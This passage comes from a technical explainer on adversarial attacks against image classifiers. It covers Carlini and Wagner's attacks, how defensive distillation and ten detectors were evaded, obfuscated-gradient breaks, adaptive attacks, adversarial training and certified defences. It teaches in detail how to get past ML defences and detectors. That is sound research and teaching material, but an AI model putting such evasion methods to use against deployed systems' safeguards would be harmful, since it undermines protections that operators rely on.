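The L∞ distance has a gradient only for the pixel with the largest change. Carlini and Wagner first tried minimising this distance plus c times f and got very poor results, because the search kept switching between pixels.

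Suppose two pixels have changes of 0.500 and 0.495. In each step, the loss pushes both up by 0.01, and the distance term pulls the larger one down by 0.02. The changes become 0.490 and 0.505. The second is now the larger, so the next step returns them to 0.500 and 0.495, and the cycle repeats. The distance term never penalises both pixels at once, even though both are large.

Their solution is to penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

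minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the last solution. Otherwise it stops. As in the L0 attack, the constant c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

The formula in the paper omits the absolute value, which is probably a misprint, and would let the attack darken pixels by any amount without penalty. An adapted copy of the program, *carlini.py* (Carlini, 2016), includes the absolute value. By default it also keeps τ fixed at 0.3, which makes it a fixed-budget attack, so its output does not estimate the smallest L∞ perturbation.

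In the four-pixel example, the gradients sum to 8.5, so the smallest L∞ perturbation that closes the 2.4-logit gap changes every pixel by 2.4/8.5, or 0.2824. After twelve reductions, τ is 0.2824 and the attack just succeeds. After one more, τ is 0.254, and changing all four pixels by that amount would contribute only 2.16 logits. Once c exceeds 0.25, raising the first pixel above τ adds less to the loss than leaving the rest of the gap open. The pixel rises to 0.314, which is above τ, so the search ends.

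The thresholds fall so close to the true minimum here by coincidence. In general, steps of 10% can leave the result up to 11% too large even if every run is perfect. A factor closer to 1 would narrow this gap but require more runs.

### σ-zero: a smooth count

Cinà and colleagues do without elimination and make the count itself smooth enough for gradient descent. Their attack, σ-zero, replaces the number of changed values with

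Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), where σ = 0.001

Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. A smaller σ makes the approximation sharper. The table applies the approximation to the L2 solution of the four-pixel example and compares its slope with that of the squared distance.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.091 | 0.046 |
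| Contribution to the smooth count | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Slope of the smooth count | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| Slope of the squared distance | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The gradient of the squared distance is largest for the pixel that has changed most, whereas the gradient of the smooth count is larger for small changes in this example. It is about 240 times as large for the fourth pixel as for the first, so gradient descent tends to remove small changes and leave large ones alone.

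σ-zero minimises the smooth count, divided by the number of values in the image, plus an untargeted logit margin loss. It has no penalty constant to search for. While the image keeps its correct label, the loss usually dominates the gradient. Once the label changes, the loss is zero and only the count remains. The attack rescales the gradient in every iteration so that its largest component is 1, which keeps the steps large even when the count's own gradient is tiny.

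When Cinà and colleagues tested the parts of σ-zero separately, they found that the smooth count alone led it to change every value in the image by a small amount. After each step, σ-zero therefore resets to zero any change smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises slightly whenever the image is adversarial, and falls slightly whenever it is not. These adjustments shrink along with the step size, and the attack keeps the adversarial image with the fewest changed values.

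On the four-pixel example, the first iteration finds the answer. The rescaled gradient is (1, 0.75, 0.25, 0.125) and the initial step size is 1. The box constraint limits the first two changes to 0.5, and the threshold removes the last two. The two remaining pixel changes contribute 3.5 logits, more than the 2.4 required.

A value that σ-zero resets to zero can change again in a later iteration, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack freezes a pixel permanently. With the default 1,000 iterations, σ-zero uses 2,000 queries per image.

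Cinà and colleagues count each colour channel separately, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that can change instead of 1,024 pixels. Twelve changed values in a σ-zero result could be 4 to 12 pixels under Carlini and Wagner's rule, so a fair comparison has to recount the changes in the images themselves.

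## Attacking ordinary networks and defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner first ran their three attacks and earlier attacks on ordinary networks to compare them. They then used their own three on networks trained by defensive distillation. The 2017 version of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports both experiments.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner copied the network design and training settings from the paper that had proposed defensive distillation. Each network has four convolutional layers, which detect small patterns in the image, followed by two fully connected layers and a softmax. The MNIST network reached 99.5% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network reached only 80%, at a time when the best networks reached 95%. It had also overfitted badly, with 98% accuracy on its training images, but they didn't correct this because the original work hadn't. For ImageNet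 they used a pre-trained network, Inception v3, which ranks the correct label among its top five 96% of the time.

They attacked 1,000 images from each collection. An attack counted as a success if the image received the target label, however large the change.

### Comparison with earlier attacks

The table gives mean distortions for random targets, counting only successful attacks. Each attack succeeded on every image unless its cell gives a success rate.

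| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **L0 (pixels)** | | | |
| Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| JSMA on logits | 56 | 58 | could not run |
| JSMA on probabilities | 45 | 110 | could not run |
| **L∞** | | | |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The L0 attack has the clearest advantage. On MNIST it changed about a third as many pixels as JSMA. JSMA appears twice because one version uses the gradients of the logits and the other uses the gradients of the probabilities. Both JSMA averages are higher than the 32 pixels its inventors reported. They stopped each attack after 112 pixels, but Carlini and Wagner set no limit, so difficult targets probably raised the averages.

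On ImageNet, JSMA's search over pairs of pixels was too slow to run, and without that search its success rate fell sharply. The new L0 attack always succeeded there, changing an average of 410 of 89,401 pixels, or less than 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner also ran their attack from a completely black image, targeting each digit in turn. In an earlier version of this test with JSMA, a person could clearly recognise the target digit in the images for 0, 2, 3 and 5. None of the digits were recognisable in Carlini and Wagner's images, so JSMA had changed the image more than was necessary for the network to classify it as the target.

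The Carlini and Wagner attack has only a small advantage for L∞. Iterative gradient sign, Kurakin and colleagues' repeated version of fast gradient sign, had a mean distortion 19% larger on MNIST and 8% larger on CIFAR-10, but ran about ten times faster. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, its distortion was lower, at 0.0078 against 0.0092. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless claim in their introduction that their attacks produce less distortion than earlier ones "in every case".

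Flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel is not always enough for the L∞ attack to give an ImageNet image a chosen label, although the paper claims it is. Flipping that bit changes each value by one grey level, or about 0.004. This matches the mean change for untargeted attacks, but the mean for random targets is 0.006, or one and a half levels, so some images must have needed a change of at least two levels.

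The main competing L2 attack was DeepFool, which can't target a chosen label, so it can only be compared fairly with the best case of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Their mean distortion was 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. However, their attack used far more computation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its best case is the smallest distortion from nine long targeted attacks, while DeepFool runs once and stops as soon as the label changes.

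### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks. A large network labels the training images with its probabilities, and a smaller network learns from these instead of the original labels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a defence by keeping the second network the same size as the first and adding a high temperature T to the softmax:

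F(i) = e^(Z(i)/T) / Σ e^(Z(j)/T)

An ordinary softmax has T = 1. For the same logits, a higher T gives more even probabilities. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network with its softmax at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1.
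3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with JSMA. They used 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to make the network assign each image all nine wrong labels in turn. An attack counted as successful only if it changed at most 112 values. On MNIST, distillation at T = 100 cut the success rate from 95.89% to 0.45%, or four successes in 900 attempts. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on normal images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

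A year later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported a similar result for the fast gradient sign attack. The attack's success rate on MNIST, with changes of 0.3 per pixel, fell from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

Papernot and colleagues explained these results by arguing that distillation makes a network smoother. If the logits are fixed, raising T reduces the slope of every probability. They suggested that the weights retain this lower sensitivity after T returns to 1, though they wanted further analysis. They acknowledged that L-BFGS and other attacks might still work, but saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the defence.

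Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the mean gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for eight images without distillation and for 7,908 with distillation at temperature T = 100.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

Gradients this small suggest a numerical problem. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic, in which the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ and anything much smaller becomes exactly zero.

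The problem comes from changing the temperature between training and use. During training at T = 100, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger to produce the same probabilities. When T returns to 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided. The smoothness argument is based on fixed logits, so it doesn't account for this increase.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, checked this on MNIST by measuring the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their magnitudes). The mean norm was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

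Suppose a classifier has two classes and the correct one leads by 4 logits. Brightening a certain pixel reduces this lead by 10 logits per unit. Distillation at T = 100 multiplies both the lead and the rate by 100. The slopes in the table are per unit of brightening.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Distilled, logits divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 4 | 400 | 4 |
| Brightening that closes the gap | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
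| Probability of the wrong class | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴, stored as 0 | 0.018 |
| Slope of that probability | 0.18 | stored as 0 | 0.18 |
| Slope of cross-entropy for the correct class | 0.18 | stored as 0 | 0.18 |
| Slope of the logit margin loss | −10 | −1,000 | −10 |

The distilled network is no harder to fool, since the same brightening changes the label. But JSMA on probabilities, the version Papernot and colleagues used against distilled networks, now computes a slope of zero for every pixel and cannot rank them. Even a tiny slope would be enough for fast gradient sign, which uses only the sign of each slope, but zero has no sign, so the image stays the same.

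The formula for the gradient of cross-entropy, as given in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), shows where the zero comes from. With s as the correct class, the gradient is

(F(s) − 1) · ∇Z(s) + Σ F(i) · ∇Z(i), summed over the other classes

When the computer stores F(s) as 1 and every other probability as 0, all the coefficients are zero.

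Carlini and Wagner give the same explanation for L-BFGS, but whether it holds there depends on the software. L-BFGS minimises the cross-entropy of the target, whose gradient stays large even when the target is very unlikely. The gradient disappears only if the program calculates the probability before taking its logarithm, instead of working directly from the logits.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and Su, 2025) analyses gradient errors separately for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after the attack succeeds. It proposes a loss that rescales the logits to keep the errors small.

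DeepFool's failure also seems to depend on how Carlini and Wagner ran it. DeepFool bases its step on the gap between two classes divided by the length of the gap's gradient. If it uses logits, multiplying them all by 100 leaves the step unchanged, so they presumably ran it on probabilities. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that its own attack, which also uses differences between logits, returns the same image if the logits are all multiplied by any positive number.

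### Why a loss on logits survives

The logit margin loss skips the softmax, so its slope never rounds to zero in this way. In the table, both its slope and the gap are 100 times as large on the distilled network. The only change the attack needs is a smaller penalty constant c, which the search for c finds automatically.

The loss still depends on the scale of the logits. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* points out that a defender could in principle mask the loss's gradient too, through extreme rescaling of the logits.

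Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also works, as the last column of the table shows. According to Carlini and Wagner, either remedy stops L-BFGS from failing.

Carlini and Wagner had already used this division to break distillation in July 2016, a month before they released the preprint describing their new attacks. They made small changes to JSMA, an existing attack, so that it used the probabilities from the divided logits, chose one pixel at a time, and scored the pixels slightly differently. On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

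### Two failures that scale does not explain

JSMA on logits also failed against distilled networks, although it doesn't use the softmax. For each pair of pixels, it adds up the effect on the target's logit and, separately, the effects on all the other logits. It changes the pair only if the first total is positive and the second is negative. Suppose a change would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, with no effect on the rest. JSMA would not make this change, even though the least likely class has no chance of becoming the predicted class.

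Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this weakness by making the logits larger, but that can't be the whole explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both totals by 100, so their signs stay the same and JSMA ranks the pairs in the same order. The distilled network must differ from the ordinary one in some other way, perhaps in that the logits of unlikely classes vary more relative to the others.

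Fast gradient sign is similarly puzzling because it still fails on distilled networks after dividing the logits by T restores a usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain this. The 2016 preprint of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had compared the attack's direction with random directions. On ordinary networks, the attack's direction often performed 10 standard deviations better than a random one, but on a distilled network it was only one standard deviation better.

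If distillation only enlarged the logits, dividing them would make the network behave like an ordinary one, and fast gradient sign would work. The attack still fails, so distillation seems to make the gradient at the original image a worse guide to where the boundary lies. This would hurt a single-step attack more than one that recalculates the gradient thousands of times, but Carlini and Wagner did not test this explanation.

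### Results on distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner trained their own distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at T = 100, the temperature that had given the strongest protection. All three of their attacks succeeded on every image. These are the mean distortions for random targets:

| | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
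| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

A success rate of 100% is not directly comparable with the original 0.45%, because Papernot and colleagues allowed at most 112 changed values and Carlini and Wagner set no limit. But even for the hardest targets, the L0 attack changed fewer than 112 values on average. It changed an average of 36 pixels on MNIST and 29 on CIFAR-10, where 29 colour pixels contain 87 values.

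*EAD* (2017), which extends Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack by adding the sum of the absolute changes to the distance, also reports 100% success against distilled networks on both datasets, at several temperatures.

To test whether the temperature mattered, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. Papernot and colleagues had found that JSMA's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to about 25% at T = 5 and 0.45% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner saw the same rapid decline when they ran JSMA. With their L2 attack, however, the correlation between temperature and mean distortion was only −0.05. Raising the temperature made JSMA fail more often but did not move the nearest adversarial examples further away.

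Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value", because their L0 and L2 attacks did only slightly worse than on ordinary networks and their L∞ attack did about equally well. This reasonably describes the MNIST results, where the L2 distortion rose by 25% and the other two by less than 20%. On CIFAR-10, though, the L2 distortion rose by 82% and the L∞ distortion by 77%, which are more than slight increases.

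The conclusion still holds as a judgement about security. For the distilled network, an L2 distortion of 0.60 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is a root mean square change of 2.8 grey levels, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary network. A person would be unlikely to notice either. Defensive distillation was supposed to stop about 95% of attacks, but every image could still be attacked with a tiny change.

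The experiment can't settle whether distillation made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat more robust. Carlini and Wagner report only one distilled network for this dataset, so the difference could partly reflect variation between training runs. The ordinary network had also overfitted, and soft labels might reduce overfitting at any temperature. The L2 attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation, and it may have searched less well on the distilled network. The temperature test doesn't help because its published results cover only MNIST.

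The preprint's assessment of distillation was more favorable, although it covered only MNIST. It reported that distillation raised the mean L2 distortion by about 20% and the L0 distortion by 40%, and more than doubled the L∞ distortion. It concluded that distillation added "at least some security", but far less than its inventors had argued.

### A second break, by transfer

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and hoping they transfer. The inventors of defensive distillation had already done this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), where they evaded a distilled network using examples made on a substitute, a network that the attacker trains to imitate the defended one. They used the term "gradient masking" for defences that hide useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples.

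Carlini and Wagner's contribution was to use the confidence κ to make adversarial examples transfer more reliably. Another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place, and a larger κ puts the example further past the first network's boundary, so it is more likely to cross the other one too.

Carlini and Wagner first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training images. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then stayed close to 100%. When the second network was distilled, the share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

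Two later papers repeated the test on MNIST networks distilled at T = 100 or a similar setting, and got somewhat weaker results. In *EAD*, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack peaked at nearly 88%, at κ = 40, while the paper's own attack reached nearly 99% at κ = 50. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) made 9,000 examples with each of two attacks at every κ. Its own attack transferred nearly 98% of the time for random targets, and did better than Carlini and Wagner's once κ exceeded 40. Above κ = 50, success fell because examples with such a large lead are hard to make even on the undefended network. Differences between the networks, or in what counted as a successful transfer, might explain why neither paper matched the original 100%.

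A high κ also requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner don't report the distortion of the examples that transferred, so the experiment shows that distillation fails to block transfer but not how small a transferable perturbation can be.

Carlini and Wagner recommended testing any new defence by checking whether high-confidence adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also fool the defended one. If they do, an attacker doesn't need the defended network's gradients, and a defence that only hides them gives little protection.

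By May 2017, the inventors of defensive distillation agreed that attackers could evade it. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) attributed this to gradient masking and the transfer of adversarial examples between models. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. In preliminary tests on MNIST, the new version resisted many small perturbations, but its accuracy on normal images was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network.

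## Attacking other defences, and why few hold

Defensive distillation hid the network's gradients but left most of its adversarial examples within easy reach. Researchers have proposed many other defences for image classifiers, and outsiders who retested them have broken most of those they examined. There are five main reasons why Carlini and Wagner's attack is hard to defend against:

- It needs only a usable gradient.
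- If a defence is a function that the attacker can compute, the attacker can add it to the objective.
- The attack searches afresh for each input, so recognising old adversarial examples is not enough.
- Adversarial examples made on another network may transfer.
- The attacker chooses the attack after the defender has chosen the defence.

These reasons are not equally strong, and a few defences partly withstand all of them.

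### Adding a detector to the objective

A detector tries to recognise adversarial images so that the system can reject them instead of having to classify them correctly. Feinman and colleagues proposed one that uses kernel density estimation. It takes the output h(x) of the network's last hidden layer and compares it with the outputs for training images s that have the same label:

KDE(x) = average over s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

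The density is close to 1 if the image resembles those training images and close to 0 if it resembles none of them. The constant σ sets how quickly the density falls with distance from them. The detector rejects any image whose density is below a threshold.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded this detector by adding a second penalty to their L2 attack. (They print the density formula without its minus sign, which would give the most unusual images the highest densities.) With ℓ as the logit margin loss, the combined problem is:

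minimise ‖x' − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x') + ℓ₂(x'))

where ℓ₂(x') = max(−log KDE(x') − ε, 0)

Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median of −log KDE over the training images, so the detector's penalty disappears once the altered image is at least as typical as half of them. Suppose ε is 3 and the ordinary attack returns an image with a density of e⁻⁵. The logit margin loss is then 0 but the detector's penalty is 2, so gradient descent keeps changing the image until its density reaches e⁻³.

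Carlini and Wagner ran the ordinary attack first and started the combined one from its result, which let them use a different c for each stage. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10, they didn't need the extra penalty, because in 80% of cases the ordinary attack's image already had a higher density than the original.

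In the slides for their talk *Adversarial Examples are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner give the general form of the attack's objective as the distance plus a loss for the classifier plus a loss for the detector. If the detector is itself a network, they instead treat it and the classifier as a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". The logit of the extra class is (D + 1) times the highest ordinary logit, where D is the detector's score, which is positive for images it rejects.

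For example, suppose an image has logits of 2.0 for dog and 1.8 for cat, and D is 0.3. The extra logit is 2.6, so an attack aimed at dog still has a loss of 0.6. If D falls to −0.1, the extra logit drops to 1.8 and the loss reaches zero. The formula works only if the highest ordinary logit is positive, but an attacker can ensure this by adding the same constant to every logit.

Even when an attacker can compute a defence, the first combined loss may fail. Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, which switches off random units in the network. It classifies each image many times (Carlini and Wagner used 30) and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner added this detector as an extra class, it caught 60% of their adversarial examples. The measure of variation uses probabilities instead of logits, so no single c suited the whole search. They then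 averaged the logit margin loss over several fixed dropout patterns, and 98% of their examples got past the detector.

### Results for ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. The table gives results for an attacker who knew everything about the detector, except in the two rows where an attacker unaware of the detector already succeeded.

| What the detector uses | Result |
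|---|---|
| An extra class for adversarial images | MNIST distortion rose from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| A separate network that examines the image | MNIST distortion rose from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| A separate network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10 distortion rose from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | Evaded by changing only the leading components |
| A classifier limited to the leading components | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
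| Principal components of inner layers | Failed against an unaware attacker |
| A statistical test on whole sets of images | Failed against an unaware attacker |
| Kernel density | MNIST distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.68; CIFAR-10 distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1 |
| A 3 × 3 blur | No increase in distortion |

Six of the ten defences were much less effective than their authors had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. The original tests had mostly used weak attacks. The detector that examines inner layers caught 99% of adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. It caught 81% of those made with the L2 attack, while also rejecting 28% of the normal images.

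Dropout did best overall of the ten defences. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one they had not completely broken, although the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked normal.

The detector based on the image's principal components relied on a peculiarity of MNIST. Principal components are directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most variation to least. The last components contributed far more to adversarial digits than to normal ones because the attack had slightly brightened the image border, which is nearly always black in MNIST. An attacker can leave the border unchanged. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

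### A new search for every input

Two of the detectors learned from adversarial examples made on the original, undefended network. The one with an extra class recognised 98.5% of such examples, even when they came from images it had never seen. But it had learned to recognise the results of attacking the original network, and when Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on the defended network instead, the attack succeeded every time with only 10% more distortion.

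A defender can repeat the search for adversarial examples throughout training, so this reason applies mainly to defences that learn from a fixed collection of them. A 2018 comparison suggests how much the repetition matters. Na and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples from an earlier network, along with new ones from a single-step attack. It kept about 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes of 0.015. A network trained throughout on new multi-step attacks kept more than 70%. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the repeated search may not explain the whole gap.

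### Attacking through another network

Transferring adversarial examples from one network to another had already defeated defensive distillation. Carlini and Wagner tested the same approach on detectors by training two defended networks on separate halves of the data, then attacking one with examples generated on the other. Against the detector with an extra class, 98% of MNIST examples transferred, at a mean distortion of 5.3. Between two undefended networks, the success rate was the same and the mean distortion was 5.1, so the defence added almost no protection.

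A distortion of 5.1 is still about two and a half times the 2.05 that a direct attack needs. The test also favoured the attacker, who knew how the defender had trained the network and had a similar amount of data. Transfer is a threat to a defence that keeps its weights secret, but it requires larger distortions.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, whose authors had argued for white-box robustness without proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradients that a defence makes useless to an attacker. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the perturbation sizes set in the original papers.

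Some of the defences included a step with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.2 before classifying the image, and a pixel starts at 0.62. The network receives 0.6, and still receives 0.6 if the pixel rises to 0.63, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues run the image through the real defence, but replace the step with a similar smooth one when computing the gradient. Here they would treat the rounding as if it left the pixel unchanged. If the target's logit rises by 10 for each unit of brightness that reaches the network, the attack uses a slope of 10 and keeps brightening the pixel. Once the pixel passes 0.7, the network receives 0.8 and the logit jumps by 2.

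Other defences changed the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. Athalye and colleagues attacked these defences by averaging the gradient over several random choices at each step. One defence resized and padded every image at random. They attacked it over a large number of these choices, with a 100% success rate. The researchers who proposed the defence had considered such an attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

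The table compares the accuracy under attack that the defences' authors had reported with what Athalye and colleagues found.

| Defence | Dataset | Original result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
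| Moving the image towards more typical ones (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The defence in the first row did worse than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy. Its designers had trained it against a weak attack, and it failed against a stronger one. In the original paper, adversarial examples from another network had already reduced its accuracy to 67%, below the 80% reported for a direct attack.

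The seventh defence, Defense-GAN, resisted attack better. It replaces each MNIST digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce. The attack succeeded on only 45% of images because the defence's search for the closest digit is imperfect. Athalye and colleagues showed that the defence would fail completely if the search were perfect.

These results support the idea that the attack needs a usable gradient. They also show that an attacker can easily supply one, since a rough substitute is often enough. If no substitute works, the attacker can switch to a method that uses only the network's outputs.

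### Choosing the attack after the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included one, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They contacted the teams behind all thirteen. One team did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

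They didn't need new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. One common mistake was to test a new defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit the new defence. The problem has persisted. *Keep It Real* (2025), on defences that clean an image before classifying it, describes an improved defence that had been tested only against the attack that broke its predecessor.

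Another mistake was to choose a loss that can be higher for a failed attack than for a successful one. Suppose an attack tries to raise the cross-entropy of the correct label. One altered image gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two wrong classes 0.30 each. Another gives the correct class 0.45, one wrong class 0.50 and the other 0.05. Only the second image fools the classifier, but the first has the higher cross-entropy, 0.92 against 0.80. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore return an image that doesn't fool the classifier. The logit margin loss ranks these two images correctly.

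Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so thirteen failures out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. They also acknowledged that some versions of the techniques might improve robustness.

Attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one method that works, while defenders have to rule out every method. But using this advantage takes skilled work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could carry out such attacks. Its agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences. These figures date from March 2025, and language models have become much better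 at programming since then, so the current share is probably higher.

Adaptive attacks also work without white-box access. Some defences adjust the scores a network returns, in order to mislead attackers who can only submit images and read the results. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even the best of these defences, and proposes a replacement. The paper describes such attacks as largely unexplored, so the replacement has not yet had the scrutiny that exposed the earlier defences' weaknesses.

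### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has lasted better than most other defences. It builds the attacker's search into training:

minimise over the weights: the average over training images of max J(x + δ, y), with every change in δ between −ε and ε

J is again the cross-entropy for the correct label y. At each training step, a fixed-budget attack searches for the perturbation that raises J most, and the network then learns to classify the perturbed input correctly. Madry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like iterative gradient sign but starts from a random point in the permitted range. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the network's accuracy below the level Madry and colleagues had reported. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, the network kept an accuracy of 47%.

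In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues measured robustness without relying on an attack. They used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. By repeating the test at different distances, they could find the smallest L∞ distortion that produced an adversarial example, to within 0.001. They compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one of the same design. Each had fewer than 100 hidden units, because Reluplex could not handle anything much larger.

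The test used ten images with nine targets each. Reluplex finished on both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network in 35 of the 90 cases. Across those 35, adversarial training raised the mean smallest distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Future attacks cannot overturn this result, because Reluplex proved how close the nearest adversarial examples are. But in seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the distance, by an average of 12.8%.

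The factor of 4.2 may be somewhat high for the full set, because on the ordinary network Reluplex tended to finish when the adversarial example was close. Over all 90 cases, the mean of the smallest distortions found rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3, though many of those distortions may not be the true minimum.

Adversarial training is slow. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it also becomes harder with larger models, lowers accuracy on normal images, and generalises poorly to kinds of change that the network did not face in training.

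### Certified defences

A certified defence gives each image a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on the distortion needed to change its label. For the toy image from the first section, changing every pixel by at most ε reduces the cat's lead of 0.9 by at most 5ε, so the certificate would cover every L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.18.

For a deep network, the proof has to use an estimate of how fast the lead can fall, and the estimate has to err on the high side. If the estimate were 9ε in this example instead of 5ε, the certificate would cover only perturbations smaller than 0.1. Certified defences usually train the network to make these estimates tighter, which tends to reduce accuracy on normal images. According to Carlini and colleagues, certified defences in 2018 worked only for small networks on small datasets.

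Randomised smoothing later extended certificates to much larger networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the label the network predicts most often. If that label has probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, no L2 perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is 0.32. The system has to estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. A single certificate can also take thousands of forward passes. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes images harder to classify.

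A robustness certificate covers only perturbations up to a stated size, under a stated distance measure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no defence for deployed systems that process images and text yet combines proofs, practical robustness and the ability to scale.

### Robust accuracy on public leaderboards

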